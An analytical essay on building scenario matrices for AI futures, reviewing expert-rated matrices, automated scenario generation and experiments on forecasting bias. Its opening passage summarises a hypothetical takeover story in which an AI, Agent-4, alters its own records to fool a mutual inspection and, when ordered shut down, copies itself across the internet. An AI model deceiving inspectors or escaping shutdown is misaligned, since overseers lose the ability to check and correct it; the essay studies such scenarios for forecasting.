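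In October, after a leak about Agent-4's behaviour, the US president orders an inspection much like the one in the illustration. Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, must examine each other. Elara-3 concludes correctly that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can't be sure which AI to believe. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. In November, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments.

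That is a sudden jump with several AIs, at least two of which have goals nobody intended. Whether the story belongs in the cell depends on its ending. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project story described a treaty that people design and an AI called Consensus-1 enforces, and doubted that people would really be in charge under it. If they are, the story isn't a takeover and belongs just outside the table.

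The cell was neglected in 2021, but by 2026 somebody had written a long, detailed story that covers most of it. The illustration differs only in that all its inspectors lie, whereas Elara-3 reports what it finds. That difference is worth keeping as a variation on the existing scenario ("What if Elara-3 had also been misaligned?"), but hardly as a separate scenario. A builder can save work by searching again for existing stories just before writing, because a year-old collection may lack the most relevant one.

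### Drafts by a language model

Haqq-Misra and colleagues used Claude both to argue about consistency and to draft scenarios. They combined their surviving futures for society with those for technology, removed mismatched pairs and grouped similar ones, which left ten scenarios for the next thousand years. Each scenario had its own answers, and all ten shared five assumptions, such as that humans still exist and that no alien technology has interfered.

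Claude turned each set of answers and assumptions into a description of 300 to 500 words. The researchers checked each draft and prompted Claude to revise it until it was consistent with all of the answers and assumptions. They then edited the text themselves and added the missing events between today and the ending. Before deciding what technology each world would have, they worked out how its people would meet needs such as subsistence and protection.

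In one resulting scenario, "Deus Ex Machina", a civilisation of sentient AI leaves Earth, builds enormous structures across the solar system and explores beyond it. It leaves behind a few technological "gifts" that give the remaining humans an economy without scarcity.

A draft like this makes a combination of answers easier to picture, and a reader can often spot a contradiction in the story that was hard to see in the table. The researchers also reported that Claude saved them a lot of time during the consistency check. But they didn't compare its drafts with ones people wrote alone, so their work doesn't show that a language model makes scenarios better or more varied. They expect other teams to build different worlds from the same answers, which is a good reason to ask for several drafts of a cell before choosing one.

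### A program that fills cells

Abdelwahed and colleagues built their program, Polyscene, without a language model because language models often produce inconsistent stories and fabricated information. An analyst gives it a list of possible events, with the conditions each requires and the changes it causes. The analyst also states what each actor wants, what the organisation cares about, what it already expects, and which questions should separate one future from another.

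The program then searches every chain of events up to a chosen length. It keeps only chains that obey the rules about causes and motives, contain no contradiction, change something the organisation cares about, and end differently from what the organisation expects. Finally, it returns one story for each combination of answers it can reach.

This gives an exact measure of diversity. If Ψ is a set of stories and out(π) is the row of answers at the end of story π, the diversity of the set is

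λ(Ψ) = |{out(π) : π ∈ Ψ}|,

provided that no two stories share a row. If two do, the score is zero. In the language of a scenario matrix, λ is the number of occupied cells, and the program tries to make it as large as possible.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's planning in 1972. The two questions are whether the cartel of oil producers stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. There are 14 possible chains of at most three events, including the one in which nothing happens, and two of them survive.

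| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| **United cartel** | (excluded, because Shell expected it) | War breaks out, the US resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo |
| **Divided cartel** | The cartel splits, and the US economy grows | (empty) |

The lower right cell is empty only because its story takes four events: war breaks out, the cartel splits, the US resupplies Israel, and the US economy grows. The program can fill the cell if the limit is raised to four events. A cell can therefore look impossible only because the search stopped too early.

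The larger trial covered six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each of the 15 pairs of countries may or may not be at war, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The program started from the situation on 1 January 2021, which Abdelwahed and colleagues reconstructed mainly from news data. It could use 65 types of event, and reached eight combinations with up to five events and 11 with up to seven.

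Across the eight stories, five pairs went to war. Three of those pairs had actually fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, and neither had Russia and the United States. The ten pairs that the program left at peace stayed at peace. Someone picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three that fought only about 2 percent of the time.

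That comparison makes the result look more impressive than it is. The news data already rated Iran as hostile to both Israel and the United States, so a well-informed person would have done much better than chance. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test. They counted it as a war whenever two countries struck each other's forces or territory, even if the fighting lasted two days.

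The program was also better at endings than at the events leading to them. In its story of the war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. In its simplest story of a war between Iran and the United States, Iran masses forces and strikes first. But in June 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. An official who relied on the program's story for early signs would have watched for the wrong ones.

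The measure of diversity doesn't detect this kind of error because it counts only endings. Two stories that reach the same cell by different routes count as one, even if they have different warning signs and require different responses. An analyst could partly avoid this by adding a question about the route, such as who attacks first, but this would increase the number of cells.

A second trial, on shipping routes, showed how much the results depend on the list of events. For the Suez Canal, the program found a future in which shipping companies divert their vessels, as they did from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. The following month, Tesla and Volvo factories in Europe stopped for lack of parts. The program missed that future because the story needed more than five events.

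For the Panama Canal, the program again predicted that ships would divert, this time through the Strait of Magellan to avoid an assumed blockage. In reality, a drought lowered the water, and from January 2024 the shipping company Maersk carried one service's cargo across Panama by train. The program couldn't have produced that story, however many events it was allowed, because the analysts' list didn't include a railway.

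## A large matrix rated by experts

Another way to deal with a matrix too large to read is to ask experts to rate its parts. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) did this in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, with a matrix of 15,116,544 combinations meant to cover the full range of futures with advanced AI. They surveyed specialists, ran the ratings through a clustering algorithm and got four scenarios.

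All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains staff for the US intelligence agencies, and the project began as Kyle Kilian's graduate research. In *AI Alternative Futures*, a forum post asking for participants, Kilian stressed that the project was an exploration, not a forecast, and hoped it would identify unique combinations and perhaps entirely new scenarios. Kilian and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

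### Fourteen dimensions

The matrix has 14 dimensions in three classes. Six concern the technology, three the society around it, and five the means of controlling it.

| Class | Example of a dimension | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Technological transitions | Takeoff | Slow; moderate and uncontrolled; moderate and competitive; fast |
| Technological transitions | Diffusion | Decentralised; multipolar; centralised |
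| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics | Cooperation; isolation; monopolisation; arms race |
| Control measures | International governance | Weak; moderate; strong |

The takeoff speeds roughly match Bostrom's three, with the moderate one split in two. Diffusion is about who has advanced AI when it arrives: anyone who wants it, several leading companies in different countries, or a single laboratory or government programme.

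Four of the dimensions have four answers and ten have three, so the matrix has 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 cells. At ten minutes per cell, one person would need about 1,260 years of full-time work to read them all.

That total is correct only if every future has exactly one answer on each dimension, but Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that the answers aren't mutually exclusive. A country could cut itself off from foreign AI while one company buys up all the country's start-ups, which would be both isolation and monopolisation. The two moderate takeoffs also last about the same time and differ mainly in whether people see the change coming, which would work better as a separate dimension.

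### What the experts rated

Kilian and colleagues approached universities, the safety teams of AI companies, organisations that study existential risk, and online forums about AI alignment. Respondents rated each answer for likelihood and, separately, for its impact on society and security. They gave 79 responses on likelihood but 42 on impact, perhaps because judging impact takes more speculation. These are the average scores on three dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

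| Dimension | Answer | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | Moderate, competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| | Multipolar | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Centralised | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Arrival of advanced AI | In over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| | In 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
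| | In under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |

So respondents thought a fast takeoff would have an enormous impact but was less likely than a moderate one. They also worried about power-seeking AI, which scored 0.84 for impact and 0.65 for likelihood. Kilian and colleagues concluded that belief in the classic story of one AI suddenly becoming powerful was weakening.

The likelihood scores are often written as percentages, but they can't be ordinary probabilities, because the scores for the three arrival dates add up to 1.51 and those for the four takeoff speeds add up to 1.88. A score of 0.66 means little more than that respondents found an answer more plausible than one scored 0.43.

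The impact scores have a different problem. In the forum post, high impact meant a large potential for harm, but the question in the study's appendix was only about the overall impact the respondent would expect, and didn't specify good or bad. Someone who thought a strong international safety agency would do enormous good could have scored it as high as an arms race. Kilian admitted in a comment under the post that the survey was ambiguous.

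### From ratings to four futures

The team turned these ratings into scenarios in five steps:

1. Average all the responses for each answer.
2. Pair each answer with the answers on other dimensions, remove inconsistent pairs, and average the scores of the two answers in each pair.
3. Calculate which scores are correlated, and draw the strongly correlated answers as a network.
4. Sort the pairs into groups with similar scores.
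5. Write a scenario for each group.

For example, human-level AI has an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, while a competitive takeoff has 0.50 and 0.55. The pair has an impact of 0.62 and a likelihood of 0.53.

The fourth step groups the pairs using an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, in this case four. The algorithm places four centres on a chart of impact against likelihood. It then assigns each pair to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its pairs, repeating both actions until the groups stop changing.

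| Future | Takeoff | Who has advanced AI | When it arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow | Anyone | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate, competitive | Several powerful companies | 2042 to 2062 | Society changes faster than institutions can manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected | Widely distributed networks of AI agents | 2042 to 2062 | Networks with the wrong goals get out of control |
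| Emergence | Fast | One company or government programme | Before 2042 | System failures, inner misalignment and power-seeking |

In Balancing Act, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, the big technology companies lose their lead, and online communities of researchers look for a new kind of AI. In Accelerating Change, AI companies become more powerful than states. In Shadow Intelligent Networks, researchers discover that machines can develop general abilities by communicating with each other. In Emergence, a new method suddenly gets far more performance from existing computers during an arms race in Asia. The team rated Emergence the least likely of the four scenarios and its consequences the most severe.

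### What an average leaves out

The averaging in the second step is the method's main weakness, because the respondents never judged pairs. For example, they rated fast takeoff and centralised AI separately, but nobody asked them how likely AI would be to stay centralised if takeoff were fast, and we can't work that out by averaging the two scores.

Suppose the likelihood scores were real probabilities. If human-level AI has a 51 percent chance and a competitive takeoff a 55 percent chance, the chance of both can't be higher than 51 percent, so the average of 53 percent is too high. The chance of both would be about 28 percent if the two were independent, and could be as low as 6 percent if they tended to exclude each other.

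The likelihoods are only scores, and their average doesn't work well even as a rough ranking. A slow takeoff fits naturally with advanced AI arriving in over 40 years and very badly with advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, yet the two pairs have almost the same likelihood scores, 0.38 and 0.375.

Even contradictory combinations can score fairly high. "Low capability" means that AI remains roughly as capable as it was at the time of the survey, while a fast takeoff turns human-level AI into superintelligence within days. These can't both happen, but the pair scores 0.36, higher than slow takeoff alone.

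### Equally alarming answers

The clustering makes this worse because it groups pairs with similar scores, whatever the answers mean. In one pair, takeoff is fast and everyone has access to advanced AI. In another, takeoff is moderate and a single laboratory controls the AI. These pairs describe opposite worlds but have almost the same scores.

| Pair | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, decentralised AI | 0.64 | 0.47 |
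| Moderate uncontrolled takeoff, centralised AI | 0.675 | 0.465 |

The algorithm would probably put both in the same group, and someone would then have to write one scenario from conflicting answers. Kilian and colleagues therefore matched each answer to the group where it scored highest.

The resulting scenarios largely follow the impact scores. For takeoff, diffusion and arrival date, Balancing Act has the answers rated lowest in impact and Emergence has those rated highest. The other two scenarios fall in between.

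This is a serious drawback when searching for new scenarios, because many interesting combinations mix mild and frightening answers. One example is a fast takeoff with several leading companies, which resembles Flash economy and the neglected cell in the takeover table, where several AIs make a sudden jump.

| Pair | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, centralised AI | 0.815 | 0.415 |
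| Fast takeoff, multipolar AI | 0.72 | 0.555 |

By the respondents' ratings, a fast takeoff with several companies is more likely than one with a single laboratory, and nearly as dangerous. But the study's clustering produced no scenario with that combination. The only scenario with a fast takeoff is Emergence, in which a single project has the AI.

Grouping by score can be useful, for example to a security agency that is deciding what to prepare for first and wants all the likely and dangerous developments on one list, whether or not they would occur together. A shortage of time also explains some of the design. Kilian had about six months, wanted the ratings to reduce an unmanageable number of combinations, and hoped to follow the survey with a workshop.

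A respondent can rate 46 answers in a few minutes, but rating all 981 pairs of answers would take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. The team could have divided the pairs among the 79 people who rated likelihood. With three ratings per pair, each person would have judged about 37. A workshop could then have discussed the pairs on which they disagreed.

### What the correlations add

The third step comes closer to showing which answers belong together. For example, high scores for a fast takeoff tended to go with low scores for advanced AI taking more than 40 years to arrive. When Kilian and colleagues drew the correlations as a network, the answers separated into two communities.

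One community contains fast takeoff, centralised AI, an arms race, weak governance and arrival in under 20 years. The other contains cooperation, strong governance, multipolar and decentralised AI, and arrival in over 40 years. These look like two familiar outlooks, one in which AI comes soon and nobody controls it, and one in which it comes late and institutions are ready.

Someone looking for neglected scenarios could combine answers from both sides of this division. For example, they could imagine a fast takeoff under strong international governance, or a world where AI takes more than 40 years to arrive and the arms race lasts the whole time. Not every combination would be consistent, but people with either outlook are unlikely to have explored them.

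Kilian and colleagues suggest that a change in one condition could influence another, but the correlations show only how ratings vary together. A respondent who expects the worst may rate both an arms race and weak governance as likely without thinking that either causes the other.

Some of the figures are also suspiciously high. The correlation between when advanced AI arrives and who develops it is 0.993, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Individual opinions rarely correlate that closely. Averaging may explain this, since the team pooled responses in bins of ten for one of its charts. If it did the same here, the 42 responses would give only four or five points, and so few points can easily show a strong correlation by chance.

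### Forty-six, forty-seven or forty-nine answers

Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. Kilian and colleagues state that there are 47 answers, and in a few places 42, but the factors they multiply to get 15,116,544 add up to 46. With 46 answers, there are only 981 pairs of answers from different dimensions, yet they report 1,120 pairs left after removing redundant and inconsistent ones.

The appendix offers a likely explanation. After the 14 dimensions, it has a fifteenth heading, "Superintelligence Scenarios", with three more answers:

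- The internet becomes intelligent without anyone noticing.
- Millions of connected devices become independent agents.
- Many narrow AI systems merge into one superintelligence.

Superintelligence answers also appear in the network analysis, so the team evidently used them. Adding these three gives 49 answers and 981 + 3 × 46 = 1,119 pairs, one short of the reported figure. The remaining difference could be a slip, such as counting the header row of a spreadsheet. A fifteenth dimension would also triple the number of combinations to about 45 million.

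If this explanation is right, the consistency check removed no pairs. The only kind of inconsistent pair that Kilian and colleagues mention is an answer paired with itself, which can't occur in a list of pairs across dimensions. A check like Ritchey's would have ruled out low capability with fast takeoff, and excluding that one pair would have eliminated 944,784 of the 15 million combinations.

### Did it find anything new?

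Three of the four futures resemble well-known scenarios. Kilian and colleagues say that Shadow Intelligent Networks closely follows Eric Drexler's idea of many cooperating AI services. Emergence is a version of the brain-in-a-box scenario, set in Asia. Balancing Act is a slow-progress story like those in many collections.

The Accelerating Change scenario has the unusual combination, although Kilian and colleagues call it middle-of-the-road. Its main trigger is embodiment, meaning that AI makes rapid gains by learning through a real or simulated body, or from a new kind of data. Safety standards and governance also improve, despite intense competition among countries and companies. The team notes that similar scenarios seldom include these features.

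Better safety during a race is worth exploring because most stories about races assume that safety suffers. A company might invest in safety because its customers would leave after a serious accident, or because its government won't buy unreliable weapons. But the study doesn't explain why governance improves in Accelerating Change, so readers can't tell whether the combination is an insight or a by-product of the scoring. A usable story would need causes for both features.

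Later writers don't seem to have taken up the combination. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, lists the study among its references, which falls well short of developing a scenario from it. In *AI 2027*, progress accelerates because AI does AI research, not because of embodiment. The British government's Transformation Economy does resemble Accelerating Change, with good security despite concentrated access and little global cooperation. The resemblance shows that the idea can support a scenario, but not that anyone got it from this study.

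The claim that the four futures "span the universe of plausible futures" is therefore too strong. The matrix allowed millions of combinations, but the team scored only pairs of answers, and a complete scenario with 14 answers contains 91 pairs. Kilian and colleagues also warn that their respondents were mostly Western, which probably limited the futures they inferred.

### How the ratings aged

The respondents answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They rated 20 to 40 years as the most likely wait for AI that can do most of a person's cognitive tasks, which would mean 2042 to 2062. Their answer shows what people in the field thought at the time, but the exact range is unclear because the study's appendix defines the same answer as 2035 to 2070. *Definitions for Conditions*, the project's separate list of definitions, gives 20 to 50 years instead. It also defines "greater than 50 years"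 as arrival before 2040, apparently because of a copying error.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless people deliberately slow development, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, a harder test than the one in the 2022 survey.

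Part of the gap is due to who answered. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, so its members already expected advanced AI earlier than most people did. Their own changes of mind are better evidence of how quickly ratings age, because they come from the same group:

- At the end of December 2025, the project moved its date for superintelligence back to 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported.
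- In April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent.
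- In November, less than three months later, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

The biggest reason for the last change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

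TheZvi read the same evidence more cautiously. *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. It argued that plans should also work if superintelligence takes longer. A forecast that had moved later in December and much earlier by November could move again.

Ratings stay useful longer if the question specifies a period and conditions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, did this. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts considered 2025 to 2030 and gave a probability for each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For one set of estimates, they assumed that organisations and governments would carry on as before. In 2031 people will be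 able to compare the estimates with what happened, which is hardly possible with an average score of 0.66. But the experts rated each risk separately, so their estimates also don't show which risks would occur together.

The dimensions of the 2022 matrix have lasted better than its ratings. Takeoff speed, diffusion, race dynamics and governance are still good questions to ask about a new scenario, and they separate *AI 2027* from *AI 2040* without any changes. But some of the answers are out of date. "Low capability" meant that AI would stay near its 2022 level, which is no longer possible, so Balancing Act can't happen as written. "In under 20 years" is now too broad, because it covers forecasts of both 2027 and 2040.

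A more important omission from the list of things that could accelerate progress is AI that does AI research. The list includes more efficient use of computers, a new insight, and embodiment or better data. In this matrix, AI improves itself only after it has reached human level. The speed-up that changed so many forecasts in November 2026 began before that point, so the matrix has no option that describes it.

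## What experiments show about listing scenarios and filling gaps

The experts of 2022 couldn't rate AI that speeds up AI research before reaching human level, because it wasn't on their list. Psychologists have measured how such omissions distort people's estimates. They have also found that adding possibilities to a list, as people do when filling gaps in a matrix, can distort estimates in the other direction.

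### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Two other groups did the same with diagrams missing three of the six named branches. Everyone read that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

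People who saw a shortened diagram should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives percentages showing that they moved little of it.

| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
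| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| **All other problems** | **7.8** | **14.0** | **22.7** |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the middle group, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6. People assigned the rest to the causes still shown, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. In a follow-up experiment, people with a shortened diagram also thought starting failures of any kind were less common. A short collection of takeover stories might likewise make takeover as a whole seem less likely.

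The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The 16 who saw the diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief gave "all other problems" 21.5 percent. They should have given it 44.1 percent, based on the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full diagram. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only 16 percent. With so few mechanics, chance could explain some of the gap. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't correct fully.

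People might make this error for several reasons. Missing causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, and count a missing one under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations and found that the main reason was that causes didn't come to mind, and that unclear categories added to the error.

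This is the best evidence for searching a matrix for gaps, but the figures in the bottom row of the table come from other people's guesses, not from garage records. The experiment shows that leaving out branches changes people's answers, but not that the full diagram produced the right ones. Engineers do miss branches, though. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

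The 25 percent that AI researchers gave to "other" in the 2020 takeover survey may be too low for the same reason.

### Diagnoses nobody mentioned

Doctors make the same mistake even when reminded that their percentages must add up to 100. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 percent, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. Gastroenteritis got 31 percent on the short list and 16 percent on the long one.

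Omissions can change decisions too. The same researchers described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students in Toronto. Twenty percent recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32 percent did when it also listed four more serious possibilities. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible, so logically the extra names shouldn't have mattered.

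The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994), proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Spelling out what a possibility includes makes it seem more likely, and spelling out its alternatives makes it seem less likely. "Death by accident" therefore seems less likely than "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although the two mean the same thing.

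The theory also predicts errors when people judge each possibility separately. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each physician about only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
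| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the total should be 100. Every group also overestimated its outcome compared with published medical records. The scores experts gave to AI arrival dates in 2022 had a similar problem.

### When experts imagine too much

The Tel Aviv doctors' error is understandable, because each of them saw only one outcome. But the political psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same inflation in experts who considered all the outcomes themselves. He described the experiments in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them on Econlib (2006).

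Tetlock had political experts imagine many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, including ones that then didn't happen, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent on average.

The experts had started with the vague idea that Canada might fall apart, and then pictured particular ways it could happen. For example, Quebec secedes, the Atlantic provinces try to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each detail makes the story easier to imagine, and as Tetlock put it, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

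But each detail also makes the story less likely. Suppose Quebec has a 10 percent chance of seceding. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance that the rest of Canada breaks up, and if that happens, a 20 percent chance that Alberta tries to join the United States. The chance of the whole story is then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.6 percent. These figures are invented, but the whole story would be less likely than its first step whatever the figures were.

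The experts who inflated their estimates most were "foxes" who specialised in the topic. Tetlock used "foxes" for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs" for those who explain most things with one big theory. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but hedgehogs did better in this exercise because they dismissed odd scenarios out of hand. Perhaps the specialist foxes knew enough to think of convincing details for every strange scenario. Open-minded AI researchers recruited to fill in a matrix are therefore probably the people most at risk of inflating their estimates.

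The finding about accuracy is weaker than the one about totals, because a total of 158 percent would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem likelier was bound to look bad afterwards. If Quebec had seceded, the same experts might have looked wise.

Something similar can happen in a public debate. In the 1970s, leading geneticists warned of a remote danger that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories. Slovic and colleagues quote an observer who recalled that "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". People forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists soon regretted having spoken up. Writing a vivid story for an empty cell carries the same risk, especially if readers never see the other cells.

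### Does scenario practice improve forecasts?

A better test of accuracy is to teach some people to think in scenarios and compare their forecasts with those of people who got no training. Barbara Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues did this in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, which they describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They randomly assigned participants to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Almost 1,600 people took part in this comparison in the first year, which covered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

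Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

The researchers reported average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

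| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, middle two weeks | Alone, last week | Team, first week | Team, middle two weeks | Team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, forecasters with scenario training did better than those with no training but worse than those with probability training. Scenario training seems to have helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least news. That would suit a matrix about AI in the 2030s, but the average question stayed open for 102 days, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts decades ahead.

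The warnings are the most likely reason this result differs from Tetlock's earlier one, since the experts who thought about Canada imagined their scenarios without that training. But the researchers didn't test the warnings separately, so the tournament can't show how much each part of the course contributed. In the second year they dropped scenario training and kept the probability course because it had worked better.

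Other experiments looked at biases instead of accuracy. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working with scenarios led people to widen their confidence ranges, the upper and lower limits they set for an uncertain number. This is usually an improvement, because people tend to set their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues note that when people set limits that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, the value falls outside in 20 to 50 percent of cases instead of 2 percent. But a wider range is not always better, because a forecaster could make every range enormous.

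In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning reduced framing bias in management students. Framing bias means choosing differently depending on how the same facts are worded, such as a 90 percent chance of success or a 10 percent chance of failure. Reducing this bias can help people make decisions, but it doesn't ensure that their predictions are correct.

So the case for using scenario planning to reduce bias is modest. Abdelwahed and colleagues reviewed the practice before automating it, and they describe mixed evidence that it counters tunnel vision and anchoring, the habit of staying too close to the first assumption one meets. The evidence that omissions distort estimates is much stronger, because different researchers have found this effect in estimates about cars and about patients, and among experts as well as students.

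Tetlock still supports using scenarios. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining them with judgments of how likely each one is. For AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend linking forecasts to choices, for example by asking how an expected date would change under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement. These proposals are sensible, but testing whether they improve judgment requires an experiment. An experiment on AI forecasting could copy the tournament. Researchers would give a scenario matrix to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters, ask everyone to estimate the chances of fifty AI developments over the next year, and compare the two groups' scores.

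### Putting probabilities on cells

A matrix doesn't need probabilities, but anyone who adds them should attach them to the cells rather than to the stories that illustrate them. The Mutual Inspection, the story written for the empty takeover cell, requires a leak in spring, three laboratories and a failed shutdown in October. The cell requires only a sudden jump, several AI systems and inner misalignment, so it must be more likely than the story, though people who have read the story may well feel the opposite.

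It is safer to estimate whole rows or columns before single cells. For the takeover table, the calculation is

P(sudden, many, inner) = P(sudden) × P(many | sudden) × P(inner | sudden and many),

where the vertical line means "if". Suppose someone assumes that a takeover happens and gives a sudden jump a 30 percent chance. If there is a jump, they give many systems 40 percent, and if both are true, they give inner misalignment 50 percent. The row for "sudden jump, many systems" then gets 12 percent and the cell gets 6. If the same person had read The Mutual Inspection first and said 20 percent for the cell, the row would show the mistake, because a cell can't be likelier than the row it belongs to. Eight cells at 20 percent each would add up to 160.

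These experiments didn't test this rule on a scenario matrix. It is inferred from how well people handle questions with two answers. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the heart patient, half judged the chance of surviving the hospital stay and half judged the chance of dying. Their average answers were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. The two answers should be equally detailed, since spelling out only one would make it seem likelier. It may also help to ask how many of 1,000 takeovers would begin with a sudden jump, because *Support Theory* reports less inflation when people judge frequencies.

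The probabilities must add up to 100 percent. If they don't, the simplest fix is to divide each one by their total. That would lower the heart patient's chance of living more than ten years from 69 percent to 42. But this assumes that people exaggerated the probability of every outcome in the same proportion, and they probably exaggerate vivid outcomes more than dull ones. Going back to the rows is better because it makes people reconsider the figures.

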